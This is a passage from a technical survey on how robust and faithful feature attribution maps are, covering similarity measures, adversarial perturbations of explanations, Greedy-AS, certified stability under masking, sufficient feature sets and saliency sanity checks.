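On MNIST, spreading out the pixels lowered precision after the attack from 0.94 to 0.81, which made the maps look less stable. A digit's thin strokes probably don't have room for 100 pixels that don't touch, so the rest must come from the background, where scores are low and easily reordered.

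The selection rule can also fail to find the set of separated pixels with the highest total score, although Kamath and colleagues state that it always finds it. For a row of five pixels with scores 5, 5.1, 5, 0 and 0, with $k=2$ and $w=1$, the rule takes the second pixel, which rules out the first and third and leaves only pixels that score 0. Its total is 5.1, but the first and third pixels together would give 10. If the second score fell to 4.9, the rule would choose those two, so a small change in one score can replace the whole list.

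### Words with similar meanings

In text, synonyms can play the role that nearby pixels play in images, because an attacker usually replaces words with synonyms. If the attacker changes the important word "worried" to "alarmed", a strict comparison counts one important word as lost and another as new. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives partial credit for such pairs, based on how similar the words are according to a language database.

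For one description of symptoms, the original and attacked explanations contained ten different words between them and shared four, a similarity of 0.40. Partial credit for the replaced words raised the similarity to 0.64. The table shows the share of attacks on LIME explanations of such descriptions that succeeded, averaged over four thresholds for success. One corrected column takes word similarity from GloVe, which derives it from how people use words on Twitter, and the other takes it from WordNet, a thesaurus.

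| Measure of similarity | Uncorrected | GloVe | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in common | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Change in rank (Spearman's footrule) | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Overlap weighted towards the top ranks | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Position-by-position match | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The correction eliminates most successful attacks under the first two measures and almost none under the others. Part of the drop in successful attacks for Spearman's footrule comes from the formula, which counts a replacement as no change if it keeps the old word's rank, however weak the similarity. Burger also applied the correction only after the attacks had finished, so an attacker who targeted the corrected measure from the start would probably succeed more often.

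Burger and colleagues compared a single pair of explanations without correcting for synonyms and obtained similarities from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. A lenient measure also forces the attacker to alter the text so much that its meaning changes. To push one explanation below 30 per cent similarity, for example, the attack had to turn "having headaches" into "assuming headaches", among other changes.

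### Which distance matches human judgement

There is little direct evidence that no user would notice a small shift. Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far the center of a map moved and found that this center-shift measure matched the perceived change better than top-$k$ intersection or rank correlation. They reported no data from participants, so they may have relied on their own perception. The center can also stay still while a map changes completely, for example when one bright spot splits into two that move equally far in opposite directions.

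Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, defend top-$k$ intersection on the grounds that people can attend to only a few features. They show two altered maps of one image. The map closer to the original in $\ell_p$ distance (a family including $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$) shares 36 per cent of its top 50 pixels with the original, while the more distant map shares 92 per cent. The example proves that the two measures can disagree, but it doesn't establish that people's judgments of similarity match top-$k$ intersection better.

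Chen and colleagues also propose a measure that takes near ties into account. It averages the gap between a top feature's score and a lower feature's score along straight lines from the input to its perturbed copies. A wide gap means that a small perturbation is unlikely to reverse the order of the two features.

Kamath and colleagues did survey people. They showed participants a flower photograph with its original and perturbed maps, unlabelled, and asked whether both explained the image well. They counted three answers as agreement with LENS: that the maps were similar and both good, that they were dissimilar but both good, and that only the perturbed map was good. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-$k$ intersection. Their headline result, 70 per cent agreement with LENS, matches the first of three questions for which they gave details:

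| Perturbation | Top-1,000 intersection | LENS precision, $w=3$ | Counted as agreeing with LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.34 | 0.93 | 70% |
| Attack | 0.08 | 0.52 | 81% |
| Noise | 0.36 | 0.80 | 94% |

The survey is weak support. A respondent who calls two maps dissimilar disagrees with a LENS precision of 0.93, but the survey counted that answer as support for LENS. Agreement was lowest for the pair that was closest under LENS. The percentages could also have come from as few as 27 to 31 answers per question.

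A larger test used a different kind of map, one that predicts where people will look in a picture. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) asked people which maps looked most alike and compared their answers with ten standard measures. The best measure matched their judgments 72.8 per cent of the time and the worst 42.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If the same is true of attribution maps, no common measure can reliably replace human judgments of similarity.

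A formula based only on the attribution scores may never adequately measure how similar two maps are. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people's judgement of how well a Grad-CAM map fits an object depends on how the map is drawn as well as on its values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) dealt with the uncertainty about which measure to use by reporting rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, structural similarity, and the correlation between the maps' edge patterns.

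### Variation between runs on the same input

A robustness test that compares one map per input mixes the effect of the perturbation with the random variation between runs of LIME or SHAP. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, note that for some datasets and sampling settings, random variation in LIME alone can lower the similarity of two explanations to nearly 70 per cent. A tester who counted anything below 70 per cent as a successful attack could record successes even on unchanged text.

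Conti and colleagues measure this variation directly. From repeated runs on one input, they estimate the distribution of each feature's score and rank the features by their average. The distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features has a distance of at least a chosen threshold. The experiments use a threshold of 0.9. If both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, their averages must be about $2.7\sigma$ apart to reach that threshold.

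For example, suppose three features have average scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.38, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance between the first two is 0.99 but between the second and third only 0.55, so $k$ is 2. This value is too high, because the definition compares the top $k$ features only with each other, not with the next one down. If the scores vary independently, the third feature outranks the second in about a quarter of the runs, so even the membership of the top two is uncertain.

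Conti and colleagues also describe a group version, which adds the missing comparison by requiring every feature in the group to be separated from every feature outside it. In the example, only the first feature passes. In a dataset on customers who leave a company, LIME's top six features formed a separate group for about 60 per cent of the inputs but its top four for only about 30 per cent, so the boundary after the sixth feature was evidently clearer than the one after the fourth.

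With random forests, SHAP had a higher $k$ than LIME for every input in two of the four datasets. Its weakest result was on the heart-disease data, where SHAP had the higher $k$ for 64 per cent of the inputs and LIME for 26 per cent, with ties for the rest. SHAP also did better than LIME with decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines.

The size of the advantage depends on the amount of sampling. On the two datasets where SHAP always did better, its scores were practically identical in every run. One of these, a diabetes dataset, has only eight features, so SHAP can cover all 256 possible combinations. Conti and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples and point out that the variation disappears with enough sampling. Their result therefore compares the methods at a fixed amount of computation, on small tables of data, and may not hold for images or text.

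A high $k$ does not mean that the ranking is right. A method that gives each feature the same arbitrary score every time has a perfectly stable ranking, provided the scores differ between features. A faithful method can also have a low $k$ because the network relies almost equally on several features. When Conti and colleagues moved the true importances closer together in artificial data, $k$ fell, as it should if the order of nearly equal features is uncertain.

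## The view that the highlighted features should hold the prediction in place

The tests in the earlier sections compare attribution maps with one another. Another kind of test examines one map at a time by changing the input and checking whether the network's prediction stays the same. If a map highlights the features that matter, small changes to those features should alter the prediction, and changes to all the other features should not. This test measures the robustness of the prediction, and the map only determines which features the tester may change.

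### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, wanted to avoid a weakness of tests that remove features. Those tests usually replace a feature with a reference value such as black. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so a map that leaves out a dark-coloured dog can still score well. Hsieh and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that makes the network predict another class. For an input $x$ with predicted class $y$ and a set of features $S$, they define

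$$\epsilon^*_S(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad \delta_i=0\ \text{for every } i \text{ outside } S$$

If $S_r$ contains the features that the map ranks highest, $\epsilon^*_{S_r}$ is the map's Robustness-$S_r$. A low value is good because it means a small change to the highlighted features overturns the prediction. Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ applies the same formula to all the other features, and a high value is good in that case.

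For a linear classifier that predicts one class when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive, the minimum in $\ell_2$ distance is

$$\epsilon^*_S(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

where $w_S$ contains the weights of the features in $S$. Take the score $4x_1+3x_2-3$ at the input $(0,5)$, where it equals 12. Bringing the score down to zero takes a change of 3 in the first feature alone, 4 in the second alone, or 2.4 if both can move. Both criteria therefore rank the first feature higher. Input×Gradient gives $(0,15)$, so all the credit goes to the second. The second feature did produce the score, but the first offers the easier way to overturn it.

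Hsieh and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In a handwritten 7, for example, their method highlights some of the black background at the upper left, because white pixels there would turn the digit into a 9. Methods that use a black baseline assign no importance to those pixels.

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with an adversarial attack that follows the gradient and resets every feature outside $S$ after each step. The attack finds a change that alters the prediction, but not always the smallest one, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. To score a whole ranking, they repeated the measurement for the top 5, 10 and so on up to 45 per cent of the features, and took the area under the curve.

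### Choosing the features greedily

The definition also suggests building an explanation with a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that improves the score most. But this algorithm overlooks features that matter only together. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the larger of two numbers exceeds 0.5. At $(1,\,0.99)$, lowering either number alone never changes the answer, because the other still exceeds 0.5. The algorithm therefore treats each number as irrelevant, although lowering both by a combined distance of 0.70 changes the answer.

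Hsieh and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-AS (for "aggregation score"). At each step it draws random subsets of the features not yet chosen, adds each subset to the current set, and measures the smallest harmful change. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this measurement from which features the subset contains. A feature's coefficient estimates its average effect across many combinations, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The experiments used 5,000 subsets and added 5 per cent of the features at each step.

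The table gives averages over 100 images from each dataset.

| Method | MNIST, $S_r$ (lower is better) | MNIST, $\overline{S_r}$ (higher is better) | ImageNet, $S_r$ | ImageNet, $\overline{S_r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.0 | 86.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Plain greedy | 171.6 | 83.6 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
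| Random ranking | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Greedy-AS had the best value in every column, though its lead over the gradient in Robustness-$S_r$ on ImageNet was not statistically significant. On that measure, SHAP and the plain greedy algorithm did worse than a random ranking.

The gradient did better than its reputation as a crude baseline suggests. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that it benefits from not using a reference value. The linear formula gives a more specific reason. For a linear classifier, the best set of any size contains the features with the largest weights, and the gradient ranks features by weight. The gradient will have the same advantage on any network that is roughly linear between the input and the decision boundary.

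### Objections to the score

Greedy-AS searches for sets that do well on this score, so its first place is little evidence of its quality. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged this and added an insertion test, which keeps only the highest-ranked features, and a deletion test, which removes them. When random values replaced the removed pixels, Greedy-AS was the best method on MNIST in both tests. When black replaced them, it came sixth of nine in the deletion test, probably because many of the pixels it selects are already black.

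They also asked 30 people with a background in computer science to mark the words that best fitted the topic of a text. The keywords from Greedy-AS matched these choices with an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the gradient. This small lead shows that the keywords look sensible to people, but it doesn't prove that the network relied on them.

A second objection is that the score depends on how vulnerable the network is to attack. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) shows that a set reaches the best possible Robustness-$S_r$ once it contains every feature that the closest adversarial example changes. In the linear formula, doubling the distance to the decision boundary doubles the score of every map, so scores from different networks are not comparable. Kiourti and colleagues found large differences in scores between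 accurate and badly trained networks. A tester could divide each score by the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction when all features can vary. In the linear example, this gives 1.25 for the first feature and 1.67 for the second, at any distance from the boundary.

Division would not help if the attack exploits pixel patterns that play little part in ordinary predictions. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that such patterns explained why SHAP beat their method, Greedy-AS, in the deletion test on ImageNet. Greedy-AS may also rely on them, because it uses attacks to choose its features. Hsieh and colleagues answered that the regions it highlights still look meaningful.

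*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects more generally that perturbed inputs may lie outside the network's training data. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) point out that the output can change dramatically for such inputs, and that changing an important feature does not always change the output, as in the example of the classifier with two high numbers.

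Greedy-AS's running time limits its use on large images. Finding the top 20 per cent of the features took 14 seconds for a digit and 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.02 seconds for the photograph's gradient and 112 for SHAP. At that rate, a thousand photographs would take about 38 hours. This may be an underestimate, because the timed runs probably used lighter settings. Four steps, each with 5,000 subsets and 100 attack steps per subset, require two million gradient computations per image, and finishing in 136 seconds would mean doing about 15,000 a second. Scoring an existing map takes much less computation, because it needs only one attack search for each set size.

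Hsieh and colleagues also measured robustness in the older sense, by checking how many of the top 20 per cent of pixels on MNIST changed under small perturbations. Greedy-AS had done best when they tested the prediction, but on this measure only random rankings were less stable. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely new set), random rankings scored 0.85, Greedy-AS 0.61, the gradient 0.45 and Integrated Gradients 0.38. Hsieh and colleagues attributed the instability of Greedy-AS to the network, whose decision boundary the method follows closely.

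### Guarantees when features are added

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, keep the highest-scored quarter of an image, set the rest to zero, and test whether the prediction holds as they restore parts of the image. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish in both the full image and the selected quarter, but changed its answer to "axolotl" when they added a single patch to the selection. Conti and colleagues distinguish this approach from the usual tests because it perturbs the explanation instead of the input.

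Xue and colleagues call a selection stable if adding any other features leaves the predicted class unchanged. If an image has 64 patches and 16 are selected, there are $2^{48}$ possible additions (about 280 trillion), which is too many to check, so they use two weaker properties. A selection is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ patches to it never changes the class. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if removing up to $r$ unselected patches from the full image never changes the class.

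A correct map can fail this test. Suppose a classifier says "yes" when $2x_1+2x_2-3x_3$ is positive. At $(1,1,1)$ the score is 1, and the contributions are exactly $(2,2,-3)$. Selecting only the first feature and setting the others to 0 gives a score of 2, but adding the third lowers it to −1 and changes the answer to "no". If the first two features are selected, the score stays positive when the third is added. The map fails because only one feature was selected, even though its contributions are correct.

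To guarantee stability, Xue and colleagues modify the network. They replace the classifier $h$ with its average over many randomly masked copies of the input:

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[h(x\odot s)\big],\qquad \Pr[s_i=1]=\lambda$$

The product $x\odot s$ keeps feature $i$ where $s_i=1$ and sets it to zero elsewhere, so each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. The guarantee follows in three steps:

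1. Take two selections that differ in $r$ patches. The random mask hides each of these patches with probability $1-\lambda$, so the chance that at least one remains visible is at most $\lambda r$.
2. If all of them are hidden, $h$ receives the same input in both cases. Its class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the averages for the two selections differ by at most $\lambda r$.
3. The leading class can therefore lose at most $\lambda r$, and any other class can gain at most $\lambda r$. The leader stays ahead as long as $2\lambda r$ is smaller than its original lead.

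The certified radius is thus

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities of the smoothed classifier. For incremental stability the tester computes them on the selection, and for decremental stability on the full image. With a lead of 0.6 and $\lambda=1/4$, the radius is 1.2, which covers one added patch. The lead cannot exceed 1, so $\lambda$ also sets an upper limit:

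| Chance of keeping a patch, $\lambda$ | Largest possible radius | Selected patches still visible on average, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2 |

Full stability would follow if both radii reached 24, half of the 48 unselected patches. That requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/48, and the network would then receive, on average, little more than one patch of the full image.

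The proof does not need the patches to be masked independently, so Xue and colleagues designed a scheme with only 64 different masks. Running the network once with each mask gives the exact average.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed network, not the original. Xue and colleagues retrained their networks on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for ResNet-50. They called the loss small, but in a later paper, a team that included Xue and Wong called it significant at low $\lambda$. The certified radii also seem to greatly understate the true stability. When Xue and colleagues attacked 250 images, the selections often withstood the addition or removal of up to half the patches, although a failed attack doesn't prove that a selection is stable.

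### Estimating how often the prediction holds

That later paper, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, asks how often additions change the prediction instead of whether any of them can. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\mathrm{class}(x\odot\alpha')=\mathrm{class}(x\odot\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the selected features, and $\alpha'$ is a random choice among all selections that add up to $r$ features to it. The tester draws $N$ such additions and counts how many preserve the class. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\eta$, it is enough that

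$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon=\eta=0.1$, the method requires 150 samples, regardless of image size. It works on any network without smoothing, and it still gives informative results when the additions cover more than half the image.

Jin and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches and selected 49. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, ahead of the gradient-based methods, and all beat random selection. For a language model, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found LIME's maps less stable than gradient maps, so the ranking again depends on which kind of robustness the test measures. LIME and SHAP may also have an advantage here because they compute their scores by switching features off, much as this test does.

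A high stability rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose adding one particular patch always changes the prediction. With 147 unselected patches and $r=3$, only about 2 per cent of the possible additions include that patch, so the stability rate is 98 per cent even though an attacker needs only that patch. If all 150 sampled additions preserve the class, the tester can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 1.5 per cent of the possible additions change it, but that still allows about 8,000 that do. Jin and colleagues caution that such guarantees may not be enough where the stakes are high.

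They still recommend mild masking with $\lambda$ of at least 1/2, which generally raised stability with little loss of accuracy, especially in transformers. They also proved that masking improves the guaranteed stability rate from $1-Q/\gamma$ to $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ measures how far added features can move the output and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary. With $\lambda=1/2$, a guarantee of 60 per cent becomes 80 per cent. But the bound uses the same $\gamma$ before and after masking, and masking can shrink it. For a linear score with its boundary at zero, masking multiplies the score and every change to it by $\lambda$, so the predictions are exactly as stable as before. The measured improvements are therefore better evidence for mild masking than the theorem is.

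### Logically sufficient sets

Xue and colleagues let unselected features be either present or zero. A stricter definition from formal logic lets them take any value in a neighbourhood $\Omega(x)$. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call a set $X$ an explanation if

$$\text{for all } x'\in\Omega(x):\quad \big(x'_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in X\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x')=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

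If the neighbourhood is a ball of radius $\epsilon$, this holds exactly when the smallest harmful change to the remaining features is larger than $\epsilon$. The guarantee is therefore a provable version of a high Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$. The set of all features always qualifies, so researchers look for minimal sets, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a program that proves properties of networks checks whether each feature in turn can be dropped. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) instead trains a network to produce a sufficient set along with its prediction, and also considers sets that keep the prediction unchanged only with high probability.

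Exact proofs do not scale to large networks. Boumazouza and colleagues use faster, conservative bounds, so the resulting set of features is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. In March 2026 they reported the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

### Several sets can hold the same prediction

In the classifier that needs one number above 0.5, each of the two high numbers is a minimal sufficient set. A procedure that tries to drop each number in turn returns the one it tries last. The same can happen with text, as in the earlier film review with two damning phrases. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that many methods return only one such set, whereas Shapley values give interchangeable words equal credit.

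Photographs often have several sufficient sets too. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for the smallest groups of patches that still gave a confident classification. It found about two groups per image when the groups could not overlap, and about five when two groups could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) examined 5,000 ImageNet photographs on a grid of 49 patches and required 90 per cent of the original confidence. Only about 30 per cent of the images had more than one group, again with one shared patch allowed. For the overall average to be five, those images would need an average of more than 14 groups each, so the two searches probably used different settings. Both still found many images that a network can recognise from more than one group of patches.

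A sufficient set also need not make sense to a person. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) extracts subsets of pixels from CIFAR-10 images that networks still classify with at least 99 per cent confidence, and treats reliance on such subsets as a defect of the networks.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that, for classifiers it calls monotonic, every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every necessary set. In the two-number classifier, the only necessary set is the pair, which overlaps with both sufficient sets. The theorem does not require two sufficient sets to overlap.

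Suppose a lender refuses anyone with too much debt or too short a period of employment, and a borrower has both problems. A map that highlights only debt passes the tests of sufficiency, because the debt alone guarantees a refusal. But paying it off would not help the borrower, because the employment record also guarantees a refusal. Robustness-$S_r$ detects this, because no change to the debt alone alters the decision. However, if a nearly identical application received a map that highlighted only employment, both maps would get the same results in all these tests, and the scores would not show that the explanation had changed completely.

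## Whether a robust map can be a wrong one

An attribution method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly robust, and its map would tell a user nothing about any particular prediction. A constant map isn't always wrong, though, since the gradient map of a linear network never changes and is correct for every input. A steady map goes wrong when the correct map moves. If $\phi^*$ is the correct map and $e(x)$ is the distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi^*(x)$, then

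$$e(x)+e(\tilde x)\ \ge\ \Big|\,\|\phi^*(x)-\phi^*(\tilde x)\|-\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|\,\Big|$$

If the correct map changes by 1 between two inputs and the method's map changes by only 0.2, the errors at the two inputs add up to at least 0.8. For most networks nobody knows the correct map, so researchers use substitutes.

### Deleting features

The usual substitute is the deletion test that Kiourti and colleagues used to measure fidelity. It correlates the drop in output with the total score of the deleted features. If all features have the same score, every set of a given size has the same total, and the correlation is undefined.

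Yeh and colleagues use a squared error instead, which they call infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The tester draws the change $I$ at random. The first term is the fall in output that the map predicts, and the second is the actual fall. The scores here are per unit of change in a feature, so a Shapley value must first be divided by the feature's value.

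The table gives the infidelity of several maps for the network that returns the larger of two numbers. The tester sets the first number, the second, or both to zero, each with equal probability.

| Map | At $(1,\,0.99)$ | At $(1,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.162 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=10$ | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| Shapley values | 0.163 | 0.002 |
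| Always $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0.162 | 0.122 |

The constant map does as well as any other at the first input, because two nearly equal numbers should get nearly equal credit. At the second input, its error is more than 30 times the gradient's.

The scores also depend on how the tester changes the input. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the gradient has twice the infidelity of the Shapley values, but it has none when the tester makes tiny changes to one number at a time. Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices of $I$ make different methods optimal. One choice gives the gradient, and another gives an attribution that equals the Shapley values after multiplication by the input. For photographs they deleted whole squares, because the pixels around a single deleted pixel still carry most of its information.

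Ju and colleagues showed how easily this choice can determine which method scores best. They tested three methods on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction. Marg averages over replacement words to which a language model assigns a high probability. HEDGE scores a phrase after replacing the other words with padding. The table gives scores for three versions of the test, where higher is better.

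| What the tester does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues concluded that a deletion test is an attribution method, so it measures how well two methods agree and not whether either is faithful. That goes a little too far, because the fall in output after a deletion is a fact about the network. But it only shows how the network responds to one kind of change, which often produces an input the network would never otherwise receive. Retraining the network without the deleted features would avoid such inputs, but Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues object that the retrained network may differ from the one under study.

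### When smoothing helps and when it costs

Yeh and colleagues argue that robustness and faithfulness can improve together. They proved that averaging a map over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, gives a maximum sensitivity no higher than the average sensitivity at those inputs. For the averaged map $\phi_k$, they also derived

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k,x)\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\ \times\ \text{average of } \mathrm{INFD}(\phi,z)\text{ over nearby inputs } z$$

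$C_1$ is small when the network's response to the deletions varies little across nearby inputs compared with the size of the map's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors at different inputs cancel. With $C_1=0.04$, the theorem guarantees an improvement over the average if $C_2$ is below 0.6. The paper's condition, $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2$, is too loose because the denominator is negative once $C_1$ exceeds $\tfrac14$.

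In the two-number example, light smoothing halves the gradient's infidelity at $(1,\,0.99)$, where the errors on either side of the line $x_1=x_2$ cancel. Heavy smoothing at $(1,\,0.1)$ mixes in many inputs where the network responds differently, which raises infidelity from 0.003 to 0.108.

Yeh and colleagues compared maps before and after smoothing. The MNIST rows use scores per unit of change, and the other rows use scores multiplied by the input.

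| Data and method | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing clearly reduced both sensitivity and infidelity on MNIST. On ImageNet it halved sensitivity but left infidelity almost unchanged, so the maps became more robust with little change in accuracy. In the same comparison, a map computed to minimise infidelity directly had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet (0.04) but also the highest sensitivity (1.33). On MNIST it scored best on both measures.

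In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the network, so a robust network gives robust maps without loss of faithfulness. For other networks, smoothing makes the maps strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and found supporting evidence with six attribution methods on four network architectures. This is compatible with the result of Yeh and colleagues, who gave conditions under which smoothing helps but did not show that those conditions always hold.

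The price also depends on what the map should be faithful to. The average of the gradients at noisy copies is the gradient of the network's average output over those copies:

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad therefore exactly describes a blurred version of the network. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) calls the resulting discrepancy with the original network an "explanation gap". *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) measures fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient, and finds that more smoothing lowers fidelity but makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training. Smoothing can never improve fidelity by that definition, yet at $(1,\,0.99)$ the smoothed map is far from the gradient and predicts the effect of deletions better than the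 gradient does.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that stabilising maps slightly lowered some methods' scores on ordinary faithfulness measures but greatly raised their scores on versions designed to withstand noise. The paper suggests that unstabilised maps may overfit artifacts. The result may also reflect the problem Ju and colleagues described, in which a test favours the method most like it. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) notes that most methods make such trade-offs implicitly, and proposes letting the user choose the trade-off and computing the explanation that fits it.

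### Correct scores for simple models

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues avoided substitutes by using models simple enough that each feature's contribution is known. In logistic regression, the log odds equal $\sum_m w_m x_m$ plus a constant, so feature $m$ contributes $w_m x_m$. Naive Bayes gives a similar sum because it treats features as independent within each class.

They trained both models on 20 tabular datasets and compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature with values from other rows and averages the change in output. The table gives averages over the datasets.

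| Measure | Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio (lower is more robust) | Logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| | Naive Bayes | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with correct scores | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| | Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity to correct scores | Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

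LIME was the least robust method and the most accurate by cosine similarity. It also led on Euclidean similarity, but by as little as 0.397 to 0.394. (One of the paper's tables swaps the labels of these two measures, which doesn't affect LIME's lead.) SHAP was the most robust method and the least accurate on every measure. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy are "orthogonal" and need separate study. Three methods are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but they do show that the most robust method can be the least accurate.

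The robustness figures come from three noisy copies of each input, with noise about as large as the normal spread of a feature. The correct scores change a good deal under such noise, since $w_m x_m$ changes with $x_m$. The comparison leaves out the Lipschitz ratio of the correct scores, so a reader can't tell whether LIME's scores changed too much or SHAP's too little.

LIME's lead also depended on how the researchers scaled the data. When they rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while SHAP's stayed at 0.40. Naive Bayes showed no such effect, and the researchers did not explain why. The difference probably arises because $w_m x_m$ measures a feature's contribution from zero, and rescaling changes which value is zero. Input×Gradient failed the constant-shift test for the same reason. The naive Bayes scores compare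 how likely a value is under each class, which rescaling doesn't change. So even for a white-box model, a map is "correct" only relative to a baseline.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A map can be steady because it mostly depicts the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random values and comparing the resulting maps with the original. The first version of the experiment randomises the layers cumulatively, starting from the output layer, in 17 stages for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. The second randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

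When the network's weights were randomised in stages, starting with the top layers, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stayed visible because these methods multiply by the input, and a picture remains recognisable when its pixels are multiplied by random numbers.

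Another experiment trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, so the networks could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like these maps. It would probably also do well on many robustness tests, since imperceptible noise barely moves an object's edges.

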